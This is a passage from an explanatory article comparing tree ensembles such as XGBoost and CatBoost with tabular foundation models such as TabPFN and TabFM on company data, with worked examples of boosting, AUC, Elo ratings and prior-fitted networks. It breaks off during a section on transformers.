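# Will foundation models overtake tree ensembles on company data?

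## Company tables, tree ensembles and foundation models

Tabular prediction means estimating an unknown value in one row of a table from other rows where that value is known. Credit scoring, fraud detection and product recommendation all depend on it, according to *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data* (Zhang, Ansari and colleagues, 2026). For most of the past decade companies have made such predictions with tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. Neural networks pretrained on artificial tables now lead the best-known public benchmark. People disagree about whether these networks also win on real company records, partly because they mean different things by "win".

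### Will this invoice be paid late?

Suppose a company has sent out an invoice and wants to know whether the customer will pay late. Each past invoice is a row in a table, with columns for the amount, country, customer number and due date, and a target column for the outcome. A predictor fits the rows with known outcomes, then gives a probability of late payment for each open invoice. The task is classification if the target is a category, such as late or on time, and regression if it is a number, such as days late.

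*Predicting Account Receivables with Machine Learning* (Appel, Malfatti and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that IBM researchers built for a multinational bank to predict which invoices would be paid late. The team had 91,562 invoices from 2,229 customers in the Americas, and counted an invoice as late if the money came more than five days after the due date. The raw columns held almost nothing about the customers, so the team used feature engineering to build new columns from each customer's history: how many earlier invoices had been late, by how many days on average, and whether the customer had paid the latest bill. The finished system was right about 81% of the time on later invoices, compared with 54.5% for guessing "late" every time.

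Company data differ from tidy textbook tables in several ways, and the bank's project ran into most of them. One is drift, where patterns change over time. Customers paid more promptly as the months passed, so 61% of the training invoices were late, compared with 55% of the later ones held back for testing. The tree ensembles did best when the history columns covered only the previous four months, and adding older history made them worse.

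Missing cells caused trouble too. A first-time customer has no average lateness, and a zero in that cell would suggest a record of always paying on time, so the team filled in the column's average instead. In other systems, missing values are harder to spot. In *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks*, Kim, Schambach and colleagues (2026) at SAP, the German business software company, describe missing values stored as "00000000", which a computer will treat as real data.

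Company tables also contain codes, which are names that look like numbers (product 20 is not twice product 10). *SALT* (Klein, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that SAP released from one real company's sales system. It has 187,562 different product codes and 18,097 codes for the customers receiving the goods. Many codes appear too rarely for a model to learn much about them. Their meanings also don't carry over between firms. Kim and colleagues give the example of material number 1000023, which could be a turbine at one firm and a cardboard box at another.

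The same dataset covers 500,908 orders with 2.3 million order lines, spread over four tables that share keys: orders, order lines, customers and addresses. Most predictors accept only one flat table, so somebody has to decide how to join the four. Klein and colleagues made one row per order line. The choice is harder with a customer's whole payment history, because many past invoices have to fit into one row.

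Kim and colleagues compared 557 prediction tasks from SAP's internal collection with 276 public ones. The company tasks had more text and codes, more drift, more possible classes and more lopsided outcomes. Their sizes also varied more, though not all were huge. The SAP collection is private and comes from a single vendor, so outsiders cannot check how well it represents companies in general, but it is much larger than any public set of business tables in the comparison.

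### Decision trees and boosting

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on columns, such as whether the amount is above $10,000 or whether the customer has paid late before. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, and for a numerical target the leaf's prediction is the average outcome of the training rows that reached it. An algorithm grows the tree by trying the possible cut points in every column, keeping the cut that leaves the smallest squared error, and repeating the search on each side. A cut depends only on the order of the values, not their scale, which is one reason trees can handle messy columns.

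One small tree predicts crudely, so practitioners combine many. A random forest grows its trees separately, on different random samples of the rows, and averages their predictions. Boosting grows trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain. Friedman (2001) introduced gradient boosting in *Greedy function approximation* and recommended it for "less than clean data". XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common implementations of gradient boosting today.

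Four invoices are enough to show the procedure. Their sizes are 1, 2, 3 and 4 thousand dollars, and the customers paid them 0, 0, 10 and 10 days late.

Boosting starts from the average, so the first prediction is 5 days for every invoice. The errors, or residuals, are −5, −5, +5 and +5, and their squares add up to 100. Next comes a tree with a single cut. A cut at size 1.5 or at 3.5 would bring the squared error down to about 67. A cut at 2.5 brings it to zero, so the algorithm takes that one, and the tree predicts −5 for the small invoices and +5 for the large ones. Boosting then adds only a fraction of this tree to the running prediction. That fraction is the learning rate, written η:

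$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\,T_m(x)$$

Here $F_m$ is the prediction after $m$ trees and $T_m$ is the newest tree. With η = 0.5, the first tree moves the predictions to 2.5 and 7.5, leaving residuals of ±2.5. A second tree makes the same cut and moves the predictions to 1.25 and 8.75.

| Invoice size | Days late | Start | After tree 1 | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
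| 2 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 |

Every round halves the error, and after ten trees it is below 0.005 days.

A learning rate of 1 would have fit the four invoices above in one round, without half-steps. But real invoices also reflect accidents, such as a clerk on holiday or a lost letter, and full steps copy those accidents into the model. In experiments reported in *Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, rates of 0.1 or less gave much better predictions on new data. The default in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, is 0.1. Smaller steps need more trees. IBM's team used a rate of 0.01 with 100 trees, which would still leave each prediction for the four invoices 1.8 days off.

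The method also works with losses other than squared error. *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (2026) gives the general form in an appendix. Each tree fits the direction in which changing the prediction would reduce the chosen loss fastest. For a late-or-on-time target with the usual loss, that direction is the true label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability.

### Foundation models for tables

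*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which introduced the term, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The most familiar examples are the language models behind chatbots, which take in a sequence of words, where order matters, and produce more words. *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) points out that a table has two dimensions, and that swapping two rows or two columns doesn't change its meaning. TabFM, Google's foundation model for tables, takes a whole table as one input, such as paid and open invoices together, and returns a prediction for each open invoice. It learns from the paid invoices without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Google trained it on hundreds of millions of artificial tables and no real company's records. It is also small, with about 400 million parameters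 (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026, *TabFM*), compared with 175 billion in the 2020 language model GPT-3. Boosting with XGBoost requires training from scratch on every new table, while TabFM is already trained.

### Measuring who is ahead

For yes-or-no targets, the usual measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If a model gives two late invoices scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two punctual ones 0.5 and 0.2, three of the four late-punctual pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the score above which the company chooses to chase an invoice.

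For numerical targets the usual measure is root mean squared error, or RMSE:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value and $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction. In the boosting example, the RMSE falls from 5 days to 2.5 and then 1.25. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so three perfect predictions and one that is off by 10 days also give an RMSE of 5 days, although the average error is only 2.5 days.

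Much of the evidence on trees and foundation models comes from two public benchmarks, TabArena and BeyondArena. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets for *TabArena* and kept 51. According to *Position* (2026), TabArena scores 30 of these by AUC, 13 by RMSE and the other 8, which have more than two classes, by log-loss, a measure that penalizes confident wrong probabilities. BeyondArena, described in *Beyond IID* (2026), uses the same measures on 142 tables with up to a million training rows.

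The two benchmarks differ most in how they choose test rows. TabArena picks them at random, so they come from the same period as the training rows and often from the same customers. BeyondArena adds temporal splits, where every test row is later than the training rows, and grouped splits, where all rows from one customer, hospital or country go into either the training set or the test set, so the model is tested only on entities that were not in its training data.

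The right split depends on the task. *Beyond IID* illustrates this with two fraud analysts who share one dataset. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random split suits her. Bob wants to stop new fraud as it happens, so he needs a temporal split, because a random one would let his model learn from the period it has to predict. Appel and colleagues were in Bob's position and split their invoices by date. The choice of split can change which model wins as well as the scores. When the BeyondArena team used random splits on two grouped datasets, the model rankings changed a great deal (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 means the same order).

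Results also depend on how much tuning each model gets. A boosted model has settings, such as the learning rate and the depth of its trees, whose best values differ from table to table. TabArena runs most models once with default settings and again with 200 random combinations. It checks each combination by cross-validation, which splits the training rows into eight parts, fits the model on seven, tests it on the eighth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. A "tuned" model uses the best combination, and a "tuned and ensembled" model takes a weighted average of several good ones. In the original TabArena results, CatBoost led after tuning alone, but three other models, including LightGBM, passed it after ensembling. A foundation model that beats XGBoost with default settings has therefore beaten a weak version of XGBoost. BeyondArena tried only 25 combinations per model, so its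 tree models probably performed somewhat below their best.

### Elo ratings

Averaging AUCs with errors in days or dollars makes no sense, so both benchmarks convert their results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Two models "play" on a table, and the one with the smaller error wins. The ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ then give the expected share of wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

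A lead of 200 points means about 76% wins, and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

Elo ratings don't measure the size of each win. On TabArena's regression tables, Kong and colleagues rate TabFM at 2055 and TabPFN-3, a rival foundation model, at 1867, which corresponds to TabFM winning about three times in four. Yet TabFM's geometric mean error across the tables is only 0.7% lower (16.40 against 16.51), a difference that may or may not matter to a company.

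The formula also uses only differences between ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary and each benchmark picks its own. TabArena sets a default random forest at 1000, while BeyondArena sets a default XGBoost at 1000, so ratings on the two are not comparable. Even a shared anchor does not help much if the tables differ. TabFM rates 1769 on TabArena's classification tables and 2055 on its regression tables, with the random forest at 1000 both times, but this does not show that it is better at regression in any absolute sense.

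### What "overtake" could mean

In the weakest sense, overtaking tree ensembles means having a better average on benchmarks. Foundation models have done this on TabArena, where several are rated higher than every individual tree ensemble, tuned or not, in Kong and colleagues' September 2026 ratings.

To show that foundation models win on most real company tasks, we have to count their wins, because an average score can hide many losses. *Beyond IID* reports that on BeyondArena's 142 tables, foundation models clearly beat everything else on half, tied on another 20% and clearly lost on 42 tables. That is a majority if ties count, but these are public tables from many fields, including medicine and science. Testing the claim about companies requires tasks like the bank's invoices, with their drift, codes and a test on later dates, and tree ensembles with proper tuning and good hand-built columns.

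Replacement in live systems means that companies switch off the tree models they run today and use something else. That decision also depends on speed, running costs, regulation and habit. Google Cloud now offers a preview of TabFM inside BigQuery, its data warehouse, where a single database query returns predictions, but companies can have access to such a model without replacing their tree models. Better accuracy may not be enough to make them switch. Erickson and colleagues suspect that many practitioners stay with boosted trees mainly because the software for neural networks is worse written and maintained. Better accuracy may also be unnecessary, since a bank could drop a well-tuned XGBoost for a model that is no more accurate simply because nobody has to retrain it every month.

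## The case for trees: their record and the reasons for it

From about 2019, researchers published a series of neural networks designed for tables, and most of the papers reported that the new network matched or beat boosted trees. But the field had no standard benchmark, so each paper chose its own tables. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2021), in *Tabular Data*, tested the networks on the tables from one another's papers.

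The two researchers, who worked at Intel, took three tables from each of the papers that introduced TabNet, NODE and DNF-Net, and added two that none of those papers had used. They also added a fourth network, which had done well in a competition. The 11 tables had between 7,000 and about a million rows. The researchers gave every model, including XGBoost, 1,000 steps of automatic tuning on each table.

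TabNet beat XGBoost on all three tables from its own paper and lost on seven of the other eight. On tables from outside their own papers, the networks were on average 7.6% to 14.2% worse than the best result, compared with 3.3% for XGBoost. The networks reproduced their published results on the tables from their own papers, so faulty code doesn't explain the difference. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon suspected that the networks' designers had reported results on tables that suited their models, or had tuned the models more on those tables.

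Eleven tables is a small sample, and one result counts against relying on trees alone. The best predictor in the study was a weighted average of XGBoost and all four networks, which was 2.3% behind. The same average without XGBoost was 6.9% behind, and an average of XGBoost, CatBoost and an older method was 3.2% behind. The networks had apparently learned something that the trees had not, although no single network was a good replacement for the trees.

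### Equal tuning on 45 tables

Defenders of trees rely most on a larger study, *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022). It compared a random forest, scikit-learn's gradient boosting and XGBoost with four neural networks on 45 tables, mostly from the public repository OpenML. The simplest network was a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which passes the numbers in a row through several layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to them, so that the network can fit curves. The second, a ResNet, is similar but has connections that skip layers. The other two, FT-Transformer and SAINT, were transformers, which use the attention mechanism behind today's language models.

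Earlier comparisons had often tuned one side harder than the other. Grinsztajn and colleagues tried about 400 random combinations of settings per table and reported the best result after each number of tries. The trees led the neural networks throughout, and the gap was still wide at the end. Removing the columns that hold categories, which many people had blamed for the networks' trouble, narrowed the gap but left most of it.

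The 45 tables were much cleaner than the records of most companies:

- Training sets stopped at 10,000 rows, even where the full table had far more.
- No cell was missing. The team dropped columns with many gaps, then every row that still had one.
- Classification tasks had two classes of equal size.
- Category columns had at most 20 different values, so a column like the 187,562 product codes in SAP's sales data could not have got in.
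- The team left out time series and streams of data, and split the rest at random.

The last point matters for forecasting. Burning Cost's *tabular foundation models insurance pricing* (2026) warns that model rankings can change on later dates. Some of the other filters probably worked against the trees, because boosting software usually accepts missing cells as they are, and category columns had widened the trees' lead. But the team also removed any table where a simple linear model did almost as well as the better ones, which left the tables where the choice of model can matter most.

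The evidence is weakest for large tables. Grinsztajn and colleagues had only a few tables with more than 50,000 rows. When they increased the training sets on those tables from 10,000 rows to 50,000, the gap between trees and networks seemed to shrink in most cases. They left a proper study of this to others.

### Three explanations, and the experiment behind each

In *tabular incumbents*, Stojanovic finds it weird that deep learning took more than a decade to become competitive on perhaps the most common problem in machine learning. Grinsztajn and colleagues looked for the reason by altering their tables and seeing which models got worse. These tests used only classification tasks with numerical columns.

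#### Irregular targets

A tree's prediction can jump from one leaf to the next, while networks tend to produce smooth curves. If the relationships in real tables contain many jumps, that would favour trees.

To test this, the team smoothed the targets in the training set and left the test set alone. They replaced each target $Y(X_i)$ with a weighted average over all the training rows:

$$\tilde{Y}(X_i) = \frac{\sum_j K(X_i, X_j)\,Y(X_j)}{\sum_j K(X_i, X_j)}$$

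The weight $K$ is largest for rows that resemble row $i$ and falls towards zero with distance. Suppose a month-end backlog makes customers ten days late in paying invoices due on the 30th, but they pay those due on nearby days on time. If the smoothing gives a row's own day weight 1 and each neighbouring day 0.5, the target for the 30th drops from 10 to 5, and the targets for the 29th and 31st rise from 0 to 2.5. A tree could have isolated the 30th with two cuts on the original targets, but it can't learn the spike from the smoothed ones. A network that would have fitted a gentle hump anyway loses little.

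On the real tables, even slight smoothing clearly lowered the accuracy of the tree ensembles but barely affected the networks. The jumps were therefore not just noise, because smoothing away noise should have made the trees more accurate on new rows.

On one of the tables, which covers electricity prices, a random forest got 85% of test rows right and an MLP got 80%, both with default settings and only the two most important columns. The forest had picked up narrow bands along the date column that the MLP missed. Grinsztajn and colleagues say it is hard, though not impossible, to find settings that let a network learn such patterns.

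#### Useless columns

Company tables accumulate columns that may not help prediction. Someone doing feature engineering on payment histories, for example, will build averages over 30, 60 and 90 days without knowing which of them helps, and most may not. The benchmark's tables had many unhelpful columns too. When Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the least important half of each table's columns, the accuracy of boosted trees hardly changed. Trees trained on only the removed half did poorly, so most of those columns were uninformative rather than copies of better ones.

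Removing the useless columns brought the ResNet closer to the other models. Adding columns of random numbers hurt the MLP-like networks much more than the trees or the FT-Transformer.

Physicists have since found the same thing in simulated particle collisions. In *Back to the Roots*, Finke, Hein and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to pick out 772 unusual events hidden among about 120,000 ordinary ones. They scored each classifier by dividing the share of unusual events it caught by the square root of the share of ordinary events it flagged by mistake. With four well-chosen columns, boosted trees scored 15. Adding five columns of pure noise cut the neural network's best score to below 4. The noise hurt the trees much less, and they still clearly beat random guessing with 50 noise columns. Results for both were averaged over 50 training runs, so one unlucky run does not explain the difference.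 However, the neural network was basic, with three small layers.

#### Rotation

Grinsztajn and colleagues point to rotation invariance to explain why a useless column would hurt an MLP more than a tree. A learning method is rotation invariant if rotating the training and test rows together around the origin leaves its predictions unchanged. MLPs trained in the usual way have this property, and ordinary decision trees don't.

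Suppose a plot of invoices has the amount on the horizontal axis and the customer's average past lateness on the vertical one, and customers pay late exactly when the amount exceeds some threshold. A vertical line then separates late invoices from punctual ones, and a tree finds it with one cut. If all the points are rotated by 45 degrees, the line becomes a diagonal. A tree can still cut only vertically or horizontally, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. Each step takes another cut and is based on fewer rows.

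In symbols, the turn replaces the columns $x_1$ and $x_2$ with

$$u = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and the rule $x_1 \ge t$ becomes $u + v \ge \sqrt{2}\,t$, which needs both columns. An MLP doesn't mind, because its first layer takes weighted sums of the columns anyway. A diagonal line is as easy for it as a vertical one.

That flexibility has a price when many columns are useless. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that for any rotation-invariant method there is a very easy problem on which it needs a lot of data. In that problem the label is 1 if the first column is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the other columns are irrelevant. To get the error rate down to $\varepsilon$ reliably, the method needs at least

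$$m = \Omega(n/\varepsilon)$$

training rows, where $n$ is the number of columns and $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". A good method for selecting columns needs only about $\log n$ rows. If a table grows from 10 columns to 1,000, Ng's minimum therefore becomes 100 times larger, while $\log n$ only triples.

Intuitively, fitting a tree involves finding which of $n$ columns matters, whereas a rotation-invariant method gives every direction in $n$-dimensional space equal weight at the start. Identifying the right direction takes far more data than choosing one of $n$ columns.

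Ng also tested two versions of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 100 training rows with one useful column. One version penalizes the squares of its weights, which keeps it rotation invariant. As the number of columns grew towards 1,000, its error rate quickly approached 50%, no better than a coin toss. The other version penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero, and its error stayed low.

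Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the idea by rotating their tables at random. This reversed the ranking, so that the networks beat the trees and the ResNet, whose accuracy had not changed, beat the FT-Transformer. When the team removed the less important half of the columns before rotating, the models other than the ResNet lost less accuracy, as Ng's argument would suggest.

The trees' advantage seems to depend on each column having a meaning of its own, as invoice amount and past lateness do. Companies record those values separately, rather than as mixtures such as 0.7 times one minus 0.7 times the other, which have no such meaning. However, Ng's theorem is about the worst case and covers only networks that treat all directions alike at the start of training. A designer can get around it by giving each column its own processing before the network mixes them.

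### When does the choice matter?

McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) thought the argument about averages had gone on long enough. In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, they ran 19 algorithms on 176 classification tables with between 32 and about a million rows. They tried up to 30 settings per algorithm on each of ten splits and trained 538,650 models in all.

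On the 98 datasets where nearly all the algorithms finished, CatBoost had the best average rank by accuracy, but its average was only 5.5 out of 19. Almost every algorithm came first on at least one dataset and last on another. The table below shows selected results.

| Model | Type | Mean rank (of 19) | Median training time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 5.50 | 2.08 s |
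| TabPFN | pretrained network | 5.89 | 0.01 s |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 6.87 | 0.37 s |
| ResNet | network | 7.65 | 9.34 s |
| SAINT | network | 7.90 | 146.16 s |
| FT-Transformer | network | 8.14 | 18.40 s |
| Random forest | trees | 8.26 | 0.24 s |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 8.46 | 0.34 s |
| Single decision tree | tree | 11.81 | 0.01 s |
| TabNet | network | 12.69 | 29.90 s |

LightGBM finished behind three of the networks shown, so it was already too simple in 2023 to say that trees beat networks. TabPFN, an early foundation model, beat every other algorithm on average by log-loss, even though it could use only 3,000 training rows per table. Where a table had more, McElfresh and colleagues gave it a random sample. They excluded TabPFN from their comparison of trees and networks as families because it works so differently from both.

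McElfresh and colleagues then asked whether choosing the right family matters more than tuning a decent model. For each table, they compared the gap between the best boosted trees and the best network, both with default settings, with what CatBoost gained from 30 rounds of tuning. Tuning gained more on about a third of the tables. They concluded that the debate between trees and networks was overemphasized, and advised practitioners to try something very simple first, then a lightly tuned CatBoost, and only then anything else. This is a good reason for a company that already runs boosted trees not to bother with networks. But on the other two thirds of the tables, choosing the right family helped at least as much as light tuning.

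Trees had their clearest advantage on irregular tables, where some columns are heavily skewed or have extreme values. Invoice amounts are typically like this, with many small values and a few very large ones. Trees also did better when one class was much rarer than the other, as in fraud detection. The 2022 benchmark balanced its classes, so it left out one of the conditions that suit trees.

The two studies found opposite effects of table size. McElfresh and colleagues found that trees did relatively better on larger tables, with XGBoost first on all seven of the largest. Grinsztajn and colleagues found that the gap between trees and neural networks shrank as they added rows. Both findings could be right, because the studies made different comparisons. Grinsztajn's team compared the same table at two sizes, which isolates the effect of extra rows. McElfresh's team compared different tables,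 and large ones may differ from small ones in other ways. McElfresh's team also limited each training run to two hours, which restricts a slow network on a million rows more than it restricts XGBoost. Grinsztajn's comparison is better evidence for the effect of more data, but it covers few tables and stops at 50,000 rows.

### Speed, preparation and competitions

The case for trees also rests on speed. In the 2022 benchmark, the trees ran on ordinary processors and the networks on graphics cards, yet for the same search time the trees were always far ahead. Grinsztajn and colleagues call this a rough comparison because the hardware varied. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon found XGBoost more than ten times faster than the networks, and on the dataset where they tracked tuning, it also reached good settings in fewer tries. The physicists could repeat their whole procedure ten times with trees, but only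 once with the network.

Competition results supported the same view. Grinsztajn and colleagues describe tree ensembles as the usual tool of most practitioners and in data science contests. Kumo, which sells a rival method for linked tables, concedes that boosted trees dominate live systems and have won the vast majority of structured-data contests since 2016 on Kaggle, the best-known competition site. Kumo has little reason to exaggerate the success of a competing method, but it doesn't give a count of those wins.

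People who defend trees today mostly argue from this kind of experience. Muyama's *Why XGBoost still wins on tabular data* draws on a loan project in which XGBoost handled missing values and imbalanced outcomes without special treatment, while TabNet needed a lot of tuning to match it. Loan officers had to know why the model had made a prediction, and XGBoost made it easy to show which columns had driven it. These practical points are fair, but TabNet is a weak baseline that ranked below a single decision tree in McElfresh's comparison.

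In *Where CatBoost beats XGBoost and LightGBM*, valeman treats one kind of boosted tree as the alternative to another. Valeman, who sells a book on CatBoost, advises companies that run XGBoost or LightGBM on data with category columns to train an equivalent CatBoost model and see which has the smaller gap between training and test results.

Christoph Molnar, an optimist about foundation models, examines 189 classification tasks from the TabBench V2 benchmark in his Mindful Modeler newsletter post *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*. The newest foundation models win most of them, but he still recommends boosted trees for smaller tables where more than about 15% of the columns are categorical and for yes-or-no tasks with more than 44,000 rows. Many company tables fit one of these descriptions. Molnar calls these patterns tendencies rather than laws, and adds that foundation models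 have been improving relative to trees since December 2025.

### Ordinary networks catch up

The first serious challenge to the case for trees came from improved versions of the plain MLP, without any pretraining. Clark (2026), in *Is Boosting Still All You Need for Tabular Data?*, writes that networks like TabNet never beat boosting consistently enough to be practical, but finds several newer ones impressive. Two of the newer networks, both from 2024, stand out.

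*Better by Default* (Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart, 2024) introduces RealMLP, an MLP with three hidden layers and many improvements, several of which address the weaknesses described above. RealMLP multiplies each column by a learned factor before the first layer, so training can reduce the influence of a useless column. It also passes each numerical column through its own small network of wave-like functions, which can help with sudden changes in the target. Because RealMLP treats each column separately, it is no longer rotation invariant.

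Extreme values get special handling too. RealMLP subtracts the column's median from each value, divides by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and applies

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{1 + (x/3)^2}}$$

A value of 1 on this scale becomes 0.95 and a value of 100 becomes 3.00, so one very large invoice can't dominate the rest. Trees don't need this step because the scale of a feature doesn't affect how they split it.

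Holzmüller and colleagues chose RealMLP's default settings on 118 tables and tested them on 90 others of 1,000 to 500,000 rows. They chose defaults for XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost the same way, and these were also better than the defaults that come with the software. RealMLP did better than the boosted trees on their main measure, an average of the error rates. On the 2022 benchmark, it matched CatBoost for regression but did worse for classification.

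This could be read as a draw. Holzmüller and colleagues kept the trees fairly shallow and few in number to save time, and a bug affected some of XGBoost's results. The comparison moved in favour of the trees when they scored classification by AUC, which a bank would normally use when ranking its late payers, instead of the error rate. The tables had no missing numbers, and the splits were random. The researchers themselves recommend trying both families. Picking the best of RealMLP and three boosted models, all with the new defaults, was faster on average than tuning any one of them for 50 rounds, and about as accurate as the best tuned model.

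Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024), in *TabM*, borrowed a different idea from trees, which is to average many weak predictors. TabM is one network that behaves like 32 MLPs. Training 32 separate networks would be expensive, so the members share almost all their weights. In each layer, member $i$ computes

$$l_i(x) = s_i \odot \big(W(r_i \odot x)\big) + b_i$$

Here $W$ is a grid of weights that all members share, while the short lists $r_i$, $s_i$ and $b_i$ belong only to member $i$. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the shared part has about 262,000 weights, and each additional member adds only 1,536.

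TabM's 32 members predict poorly on their own. They overfit, meaning they learn accidental patterns in the training data, and even the best is no better than a simple MLP. Averaging their predictions gives much better results because they make different mistakes. Across 46 tables, nine of them with realistic splits such as testing on later dates, TabM did better than the other networks and was competitive with boosted trees.

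Gorishniy and colleagues also tested models on two tables much larger than any in the studies from 2021 to 2023. On 6.5 million rows of route data, TabM's error was 1.1% lower than XGBoost's (0.1583 against 0.1601), but training took two hours, compared with 28 minutes for XGBoost. On 13 million rows of weather data, TabM's error was 1.0% lower, and training took 1.3 hours, compared with ten minutes. FT-Transformer took 13.5 hours on the weather data and had a higher error than XGBoost.

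By the end of 2024, the trees' lead in accuracy had shrunk to little or nothing on many public tables, while foundation models could still handle only small tables. The trees' remaining advantages were mostly speed and convenience. A company that switched to RealMLP or TabM would still have had to train a new model for every table, as it did with XGBoost.

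## How a foundation model predicts from a table it has never seen

A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on other tables, which most developers generate artificially. Bayesian statistics explains why this can work, and an example with two rules and three invoices illustrates most of the explanation.

### Two rules and three invoices

Suppose one of two rules determines whether a company's customers pay late. Under the first, large invoices are always paid late and small ones never are. Under the second, each invoice independently has a 50% chance of being paid late, whatever its size. The company has no reason to favour either rule, so each starts with a probability of 1/2.

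The company then looks at three past invoices: a large one that was late, a small one that was on time, and another large one that was late. The first rule makes these outcomes certain, while the coin produces them with probability 1/8. By Bayes' rule, the first rule now has probability

$$\frac{\frac12 \times 1}{\frac12 \times 1 + \frac12 \times \frac18} = \frac{8}{9}$$

The next large invoice is certain to be late under the first rule and has a 1/2 chance of being late under the second, so the probability that it will be late is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18, or about 94%.

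This prediction averages over both rules instead of picking the more likely one. A single large invoice paid on time would rule out the first rule and bring the prediction back to 1/2, so a useful collection of rules has to include some that allow exceptions.

Real tables could follow any of infinitely many rules, and the sum becomes an integral. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, which introduced this approach to tables, write it as

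$$p(y \mid x, D) \propto \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(D \mid \phi)\, p(\phi)\, d\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is a rule, $D$ is the set of rows with known outcomes, and $x$ is the new row. The formula multiplies each rule's prediction for the new row by the rule's probability before seeing the known rows and by how well the rule explains those rows, then adds up the products. The result is called the posterior predictive distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic collection of rules.

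### Learning the answer from artificial tables

A prior-fitted network approximates the integral. Its developers write a program that produces random tables, and the mix of rules behind those tables plays the part of $p(\phi)$, the prior. Training then goes like this:

1. The program draws a random structural causal model, which is a graph of variables with a random function that computes each variable from its parents plus noise.
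2. It generates a table by drawing fresh noise for every row and passing it through the graph. Some of the variables become columns, and another becomes the target.
3. It hides the target in some of the rows.
4. The network takes in the whole table and outputs probabilities for the hidden targets. An optimizer adjusts the network's weights to make the true values more probable.
5. The program draws a new graph and starts again.

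Hollmann and colleagues trained the first TabPFN on about 9.2 million tables, in 18,000 batches of 512, which took 20 hours on eight graphics cards. Structural causal models generated about half the tables, and neural networks with random weights generated the rest.

A very small causal model might have three variables:

$$z_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad z_2 = 2z_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad z_3 = z_1^2 + \varepsilon_3$$

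If the noise for one row is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the variables are 0.5, 1.3 and 0.35. The program might use $z_2$ as a column and $z_3$ as the target, and leave $z_1$ out of the table. Then $z_1$ is like a customer's cash position, which affects both the size of an order and the speed of payment but isn't in the company's records. For a classification task, the program splits the target into classes at random points.

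Hollmann and colleagues assume only that causal models resemble the processes behind real tables. They say that they do not perform causal inference, and the network can use a column to predict the target whether that column is a cause of the target or an effect of it.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\theta(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{train}})\big]$$

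where $q_\theta$ is the probability that the network, with weights $\theta$, gives to the true value. The loss is the average penalty over all the artificial tables. The penalty is close to zero when the network gives the true value a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The invoice example shows why this leads to the Bayesian answer. Suppose the program makes 1,600 tables, 800 with each rule, all with the same three invoice sizes as before and a large fourth invoice. All 800 tables from the first rule have the three outcomes that the company saw, and the fourth invoice is late in every one. About 100 of the coin-flip tables have the same three outcomes by luck, and the fourth invoice is late in about 50 of those. So about 900 tables have identical inputs, and the fourth invoice is late in about 850 of them.

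The network cannot tell which rule produced which table, so it must give all 900 the same answer. The average penalty is lowest at 850/900, or 17/18. With natural logarithms, the penalty there is 0.21, compared with 0.69 for 50% and 0.38 for an overconfident 99.9%. The developers never give the network Bayes' rule. It learns to output 17/18 directly because that answer minimizes the average penalty.

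After training, a company simply puts its own invoices where the artificial table used to be.

The guarantee covers only tables from the prior. Neuralk-AI's report on its own foundation models, *Seldon TFM family* (2026), states that the method works on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the artificial ones. The first TabPFN's prior was narrow. Hollmann and colleagues designed the model for tables with no missing cells and at most 1,000 training rows, 100 numerical columns and ten classes, which would exclude most of the company tables described so far.

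### From rows to cells and back to rows

These networks are transformers, which split their input into tokens and represent each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, the attention mechanism scores how relevant other tokens are to a given token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to mix the other tokens' contents into that token.

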